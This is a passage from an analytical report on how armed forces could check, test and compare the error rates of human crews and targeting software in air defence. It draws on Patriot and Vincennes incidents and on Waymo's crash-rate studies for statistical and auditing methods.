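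As another measure of distrust, the West Point study reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the trials counted, and the comparison group in 45.1%. These figures are probably much too high. The paper counts anyone who didn't switch answers as rejecting the advice, and the number of trials counted is about what all the easier rounds with AI advice would produce. The rejections therefore seem to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, even if they don't distrust the machine.

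They also cite the Vincennes as a case of a crew rejecting a machine's correct output, but Aegis had never identified the aircraft as an airliner. The factory experiment is better evidence that distrusting a machine can do harm, though wrongly rejecting an item in a factory is very different from responding to an incoming missile.

### What makes a check work

An operator's ability to catch machine errors probably depends most on having information independent of the machine's. If she sees only the machine's label, she has little basis for questioning it. If the machine relies on radar and she has a camera or can call air traffic control, she can catch mistakes the machine can't detect. Douer and Meyer's weapon example assumes this kind of independence, so a crew that shares the machine's data would contribute less than their model predicts.

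The operator also needs time to use the information. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that people have more time to think before an operation but know more about the situation during it. Like Lewis in his work on Afghanistan, they recommend making as many decisions as possible beforehand, which would leave the operator only a few signs of change to look for at the end.

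Feedback should help people learn when to trust a machine, but the weaker students in the factory experiment still trusted the strong machine too little after 50 learning trials. Crews usually get less feedback than the students did. If an operator rejects a proposal and the aircraft flies away, she may never find out whether it was hostile.

People who work with accurate machines also get little practice at catching errors. If software makes one wrong proposal in 1,000 and an operator reviews 20 proposals a day, she will see a mistake about once every 50 days. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people accepted more wrong advice from consistently very accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied. Armies can add wrong proposals to exercises to give operators practice, but they shouldn't make the software itself less accurate.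 *What is Human in Judgment?* also cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people verify the machine's output for themselves, whereas explanations that are simplistic or demanding can increase misplaced trust.

### Someone to blame

Critics say that nominal checks mainly supply a person to blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this person to the part of a car that absorbs a crash. If a self-driving car suddenly hands over control in a dangerous situation, the driver has no real chance to prevent an accident but may take the blame for the car's design. Douer and Meyer warn that calling people responsible for a result they hardly influenced can expose them to unjustified legal liability and self-blame.

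This is a fair description of some checks. An operator who has ten seconds and sees only a symbol and a label can do little about outdated route data. The 20-second reviews that +972 Magazine reported for Lavender would be another example, but *What is Human in Judgment?* says that reporting is probably wrong. It attributes the way Israel used the program to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. If that is right, commanders made the most important decisions before any name reached a reviewer.

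Human checks did catch machine errors in some of the experiments. Most participants resisted wrong advice about aircraft, and people improved on the AI when classifying birds. A check can help if the person knows something the machine doesn't and has time to use it.

A small human share doesn't prove innocence either. An officer who had an hour, a camera and a telephone but approved every proposal unread would have a share of zero, yet deserve blame because he could have done more. The share measures someone's average behavior over many decisions, so an inquiry has to establish what that person could have noticed and done on the occasion in question.

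An army can test whether its human check works before an accident happens, by adding proposals it knows to be wrong to exercises and counting how many the operators reject. If well-trained operators approve nearly all of them in the time allowed, the design is probably at fault. Commanders who see that result and keep the design would then bear more responsibility than the operator on duty if the battery fires at an airliner.

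## The data a fair comparison needs

An army can test how well a crew checks its software by adding wrong proposals to an exercise. To find out whether crews, software or the two together make the fewest mistakes, it would also have to count each arrangement's mistakes under the same rules. No armed force appears to have published such a count for decisions to fire. Road-safety researchers have made one for driverless taxis. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives 15 recommendations for comparing crash rates fairly, and much of its advice also applies to weapons.

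### What counts as an error, and who checks

Both sides of the comparison need the same definition of an error. Until 2025, American companies had to report a crash if a driverless car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety therefore reviewed 736 crashes of self-driving cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Counting all 736 would have made the cars' crash rate look several times higher.

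For weapons, an error could mean an unlawful attack, an attack the commander didn't intend, or any false engagement. False engagements suit a comparison best because analysts can count them without assigning blame, for which the Vincennes and Gettysburg inquiries used different standards.

Analysts must also count errors by crews and by software in the same unit. When two cars collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, calculates that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a company's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it was. Similarly, if a battery fires two interceptors at one friendly aircraft, the error can be counted as one wrong decision or two wrong shots.

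Someone also has to establish what each object was, using evidence that doesn't come from the crew or software under test. Patriot's history shows how hard this can be. The system became famous in 1991 for destroying Iraqi Scud missiles, but later analyses concluded that it might have missed every Scud it targeted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) takes almost 60 pages to review the dispute between two official Army studies and two MIT scientists.

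In 2003 the Army said that Patriot had hit all nine Iraqi missiles it engaged, but delayed releasing the data, according to Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, accepted eight of the nine hits because enough other sensors had observed them, and judged the ninth a probable success.

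Friendly and civil aircraft leave flight records, so their identity is easier to verify than that of a man in civilian clothes who died in an air strike. If a target's identity remains doubtful, analysts can calculate the error rate twice, once counting the doubtful cases as errors and once not. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, uses a similar method for car crashes and claims a difference between people and machines only if it appears under both a strict and a looser definition of a reportable crash.

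### Four error rates for two shootdowns

An error rate also depends on exposure, the number of chances for error. Over 30 days in Iraq in 2003, Patriot's record was one shootdown per 20,500 sorties, but sorties are only one measure of exposure. The Defense Science Board, which counted the sorties, also counted 60 Patriot fire units and concluded that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

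| Denominator | Number | Rate for two shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements (9 missiles and 2 friendly aircraft) | 11 | 18% |
| Days of operation (60 units × 30 days) | 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations (60 units × 41,000 sorties) | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

A pilot about to take off would want the rate per sortie, a commander wondering whether a battery that just fired hit a friendly aircraft would want the rate per engagement, and an engineer improving the classifier would want the rate per observation. The figure of 2.46 million assumes that every unit could see every flight, which is certainly false. Also, ten batteries following the same aircraft at the same moment aren't ten separate tests.

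The rate per engagement also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles within the batteries' reach instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all, two shootdowns would have been about 2% of engagements, even though the batteries would have been no better at recognising friends. Comparing Patriot's errors per engagement with fighter pilots' errors per sortie could make Patriot look far worse than the pilots, and swapping the denominators could make the pilots look far worse than Patriot.

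### Matching the conditions

Even when human and machine error rates use the same denominator, one may come from easier tasks. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A machine exactly as safe as human drivers in Phoenix would appear 71% safer than people if researchers compared its Phoenix record with that of San Francisco's drivers.

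Conditions can also change during a study. When one company expanded its driverless service to all of San Francisco, its cars began to drive more in the busier districts. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that human drivers on the same routes would have had a crash rate over 30% above the county's. The cars could therefore have had more crashes even if their driving had not become worse.

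For an air-defence battery, matched conditions would include the same radar picture, civil traffic, jamming, IFF faults, rules of engagement and time to decide. The mix of friends and enemies matters especially. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot in 2003 was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks. Over Iraq, there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile engaged. Patriot could have scored well in a trial that simulated only a heavy missile attack, without the trial revealing the danger to friendly aircraft such as the Tornado.

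The researchers must also decide which people to compare the machine with. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found in a report on tests of a newer version of Patriot that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements, a problem also seen in two earlier tests. Software that made fewer errors than those operators might still make more than a well-trained crew.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance comparison covering 25.3 million miles by Waymo cars. The cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, so the choice of human benchmark made little difference. That choice could matter much more for missile crews if their training varies widely.

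### Missed threats, severity and near misses

A military spokesperson told Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, that Patriot batteries did not fire at six Iraqi missiles in 2003 because of where the missiles were predicted to land. If the predictions were right and the missiles threatened nothing, holding fire was correct and saved interceptors, but a count of missiles that got through would record six failures. To measure missed engagements, analysts need to know why the batteries did not fire as well as how many threats there were.

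Studies should also report false and missed engagements separately, since a crew that fires less readily than a program could differ from it only in its threshold for firing. A fair test would adjust the program's threshold until it missed as many threats as the crew, then compare how many harmless objects each attacked.

Analysts should record severity separately because mistakes differ so much in their effects. They should publish both the number of deaths and the number of incidents. In a total of deaths, the 290 people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 would outweigh dozens of smaller incidents, while a count of incidents alone would treat the loss of that airliner the same as the loss of a drone.

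Deaths also depend partly on luck. The two aviators in the Super Hornet ejected in time, but the Gettysburg's mistake would have been the same if they had died. Comparisons between driverless taxis and human drivers have a similar problem, because the taxis often travel empty and so have fewer people aboard to injure. Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in crash severity to this lower occupancy.

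Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. Boese reports that Patriot also targeted a third coalition aircraft in 2003. The Defense Science Board describes an American pilot firing on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, perhaps during the same encounter. A list of aircraft shot down would leave out both.

People and machines don't report near misses equally. Waymo cites official estimates that people fail to report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that cause injury, whereas its cars detect and record even light contact. Similarly, a crew that almost fired at friendly forces may choose not to report it, while software would log the event. Unless the console automatically records near misses by both the crew and the software, the software will look worse because its record is more complete.

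A record also helps only if someone acts on it. Many exercises before 2003 had shown that the military IFF system performed poorly. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust repair.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a program makes no errors in n independent trials. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because the trials may have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

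(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a program makes no mistakes in n trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the program wrongly fires at fewer than one harmless track in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. If it makes one mistake, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and they need about 47,000 trials.

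The exact equation works better than the shortcut for small numbers of trials. DOT&E reports that the Army intercepted every target in five Patriot flight-test engagements in 2017. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The Army's claim of nine successes out of nine in 2003 would still be compatible with a failure rate of 28%. Two friendly aircraft were shot down in 41,000 sorties, so if such events are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

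Comparing two error rates takes even more data than putting a limit on one. Suppose that software wrongly attacks one harmless track in 1,000 and crews attack two. The usual formula for the number of trials on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the error rate is 0.002 for the crews and 0.001 for the software, n is about 23,500. The crews would then make about 47 errors and the software about 24.

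| Error rates to tell apart | Trials needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 1 and 5 in 1,000 | about 2,900 |
| 1 and 2 in 1,000 | about 23,500 |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

Observing 23,500 friendly flights would have taken less than three weeks in Iraq in 2003. But measuring missed engagements requires incoming missiles, and at nine a month, collecting 23,500 would take more than 200 years. Testers therefore have to simulate most of them.

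These calculations assume independent trials, but tracks from the same night share weather, radar settings and faults. Suppose testers take 300 tracks from each of 100 recorded raids, or 30,000 in all. If errors within a raid have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction is:

30,000 ÷ (1 + 299 × 0.1) ≈ 970

The 30,000 tracks then count as only about 970 independent trials, and a perfect score would show an error rate below one in 320 instead of one in 10,000. Replaying a track to the same software adds no information if the software gives the same answer each time. A crew's answer may vary, but the crew may also remember the track.

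An adapting enemy causes a more basic problem, because the error rate in a test applies only to the kinds of objects in the test. Suppose a program completes 30,000 trials without an error, but none of them includes a particular decoy, and an enemy discovers that this decoy fools the program half the time. The enemy will then use it as often as possible, and the 30,000 trials will be almost useless for predicting how the program performs against it. People can fall for decoys too, and they might take longer than software engineers to spread a remedy. Either way, testers need to repeat the trials as the enemy learns, which leaves less time to accumulate a large number of them.

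### Replays, silent software and decoys

Researchers can make the best use of limited data by replaying recorded engagements. They give the same sensor data, at its original speed, to crews alone, to software alone, and to crews assisted by the software. All three work under almost identical conditions, and investigators may already have established what each object was.

Replays also need fewer trials, because only the tracks on which the two sides disagree help show which is more accurate. Suppose a crew and a program judge 10,000 tracks and disagree on 100, and the program is right about 65 of those. If the two were equally accurate and the tracks independent, a split at least that uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such tests. The analysts would still have to check which kinds of error each side made, since the crew's 65 errors might all involve farm trucks and the program's 35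 might all involve missiles.

However, a crew working from a recording can't call the pilot, turn on another sensor or see whether the aircraft changes course after a warning. They also know they aren't under attack. The developers may have trained the program on the same recordings, so an independent office should keep some recordings secret until the test.

Software can also run beside a working crew, receiving live data and logging when it would have fired. It has no connection to the launcher, and the crew can't see its output. An army could do this on every shift in peacetime and cheaply collect records of thousands of harmless flights, using flight plans to confirm the identity of each aircraft. This would be a good way to find out whether a program mistakes climbing airliners for missiles.

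Comparing the crew and the program in peacetime would be a poor way to measure missed threats, which are rare then. In wartime, if the crew destroys an object after 20 seconds, nobody can find out whether the program would have changed a wrong label in the 21st. Testers should set a time by which the crew and the program must both decide, and ignore anything the program would have done later.

For threats and deception, armies need blind tests with real objects in the air. An independent team could fly target drones, decoys and friendly aircraft with their IFF switched off, all in random order, while the battery simulates its launches. Neither the crew nor the software's developers would know what would fly next. The team should be free to change its tactics between rounds, as an enemy would. Such tests are expensive, so there would probably be only hundreds of them, and 200 runs without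 an error would only show that the error rate is below 1.5%. They are most useful for finding faults that the larger tests missed.

Simulation can reduce the need for live trials but probably can't remove it. DOT&E also found that Patriot sometimes failed to classify targets correctly in ground tests with mostly simulated targets, so simulations can reveal faults. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of validation methods for automated driving, concludes that one method would probably still depend partly on field trials even if researchers solved its remaining problems.

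### What driverless taxis can teach

Waymo's cars are probably the best example of a machine whose errors researchers have compared with people's on a large scale. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) has the latest peer-reviewed results. Waymo's own researchers did the study, which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and adjusts the human figures for location, road type and vehicle type. The cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

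Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026. Over 271.3 million miles, it reports about 180 injury crashes, where average drivers would have had about 1,020. It reports about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where average drivers would have had about 58. Waymo says it uses the same methods as in its peer-reviewed papers.

An independent IIHS study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. In San Francisco it found only 35% fewer, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures can be correct, because they cover different years and IIHS also counted crashes that injured nobody.

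These results also reverse the early finding, which CNA cited, that self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones. A comparison of weapons could go out of date just as quickly, in either direction, so an army would need to repeat the comparison when it changed the software.

Outside researchers still depend on the company for mileage data. American operators must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company published its miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats incident reports as a way to monitor events, and studies that adjust for exposure as stronger evidence for comparisons.

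Without mileage data, Jang could compare only the mix of crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. An army that didn't know its exposure could similarly compare the causes of wrong shots in manual and automatic mode. This might show where each mode needs improvement, but not which has the higher error rate.

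Jang also shows why the operator shouldn't be the only one to describe an accident. Companies write the accounts of their own self-driving car crashes. According to separate data on points of contact, the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model using the companies' accounts identified only seven of these. Jang thinks the model adopted the companies' framing.

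Driverless taxis differ from weapons in several ways that limit the comparison. Very few other drivers try to make a taxi crash, but an enemy will look for ways to make a battery fire at the wrong object. Taxis work every day on much the same streets, while a battery may go years without combat and then fight in a new country. Waymo could also avoid difficult roads, whereas a battery's crew can't choose where a missile comes from. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, though 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

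A driverless taxi that is unsure can usually slow down or stop, so its crash rate covers most of what matters. An air-defence battery that holds fire may lose the airfield it is protecting, so its error rate must also count failures to fire. Targeting errors are also harder to detect. A car crash normally leaves a damaged car and someone who reports it, but an army may never learn that a person it killed was a civilian. The methods for defining errors, measuring exposure and matching conditions are still useful for weapons, but the taxis' low crash rates are not evidence about how well a machine would choose targets.

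### What armed forces record and publish

Modern weapons can record a great deal, as the Vincennes's tapes showed in 1988. But the Defense Science Board found that there was "often insufficient data" to establish the exact causes of the 2003 Patriot incidents. Its full report is classified, and only a short summary is public.

DOT&E publishes some faults, including misclassified targets and anomalies in Patriot's IFF, but a statement that a system "sometimes" makes a mistake doesn't give its error rate. Armed forces are generally much more willing to announce how many targets they have struck than how many harmless objects their systems labelled as hostile.

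Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If an enemy knew at what speed and height a battery mistakes a drone for an airliner, it would fly its drones that way. But a yearly average of false engagements per 100,000 friendly flights would reveal much less. Waymo set a modest precedent by publishing its driverless taxis' mileage by small map area without revealing individual trips. A very high error rate might still encourage an enemy, and armies will probably cite that risk to justify withholding rates that are only embarrassing.

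Auditors with security clearances could see the details that the public can't. Congress's auditors at GAO corrected the Air Force's account of the Black Hawk shootdown, and DOT&E already observes weapons tests. The Defense Science Board's panel heard from Army and Air Force investigators, Patriot's manufacturer and Larry Lewis of CNA. Besides reviewing disasters, such bodies could choose which recordings to replay, hold the correct answers and publish the error rates. Other countries could give the same job to their national auditors, or allies that share systems could audit each other's.

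Auditors should also set the definitions, the human benchmark and the study period before they see any results. Otherwise an army could choose the month or the definition that made its new weapon look best. Scanlon, Kusano and their colleagues at Waymo recommend publishing benchmarks in advance, justifying the reporting period and giving independent researchers access to data. Waymo has a commercial interest in convincing people that its driverless cars are safe, but these rules would make it harder for any company or army to select flattering results.

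### A minimum record for each engagement

A unit should keep the following record for every object that the crew or the software labelled hostile, including objects nobody fired at. The unit could produce most of this record automatically.

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Setting | Time, place, weapon, software version, mode, rules of engagement, and known faults in sensors, IFF or data links |
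| Sensor data | The original track, every IFF query and reply, and what each operator's screen displayed |
| Machine's judgement | Each label, its confidence and time, and any recommendation |
| People's judgement | What the crew believed before and after seeing the label, who approved or refused, and how long they had |
| Action | Fired, held fire or aborted, why, and how many weapons the unit used |
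| Truth | What the object was, who established it, from what evidence, and how certain they are |
| Harm | Deaths, injuries and damage, including harm from threats that the unit missed |
| Near miss | Whether anyone or anything stopped a wrong shot, and with how many seconds left |

For each shift, the unit also needs to log the hours it spent in each mode and how many friendly, civilian, hostile and unidentified tracks it observed. These figures are the denominators for the error rates.

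Auditors could verify the identity of every track that either the crew or the software had called hostile, every object that hit something the unit was defending, and a random sample of the rest. They couldn't verify every harmless track in a busy sky, and a small random sample alone would contain hardly any threats.
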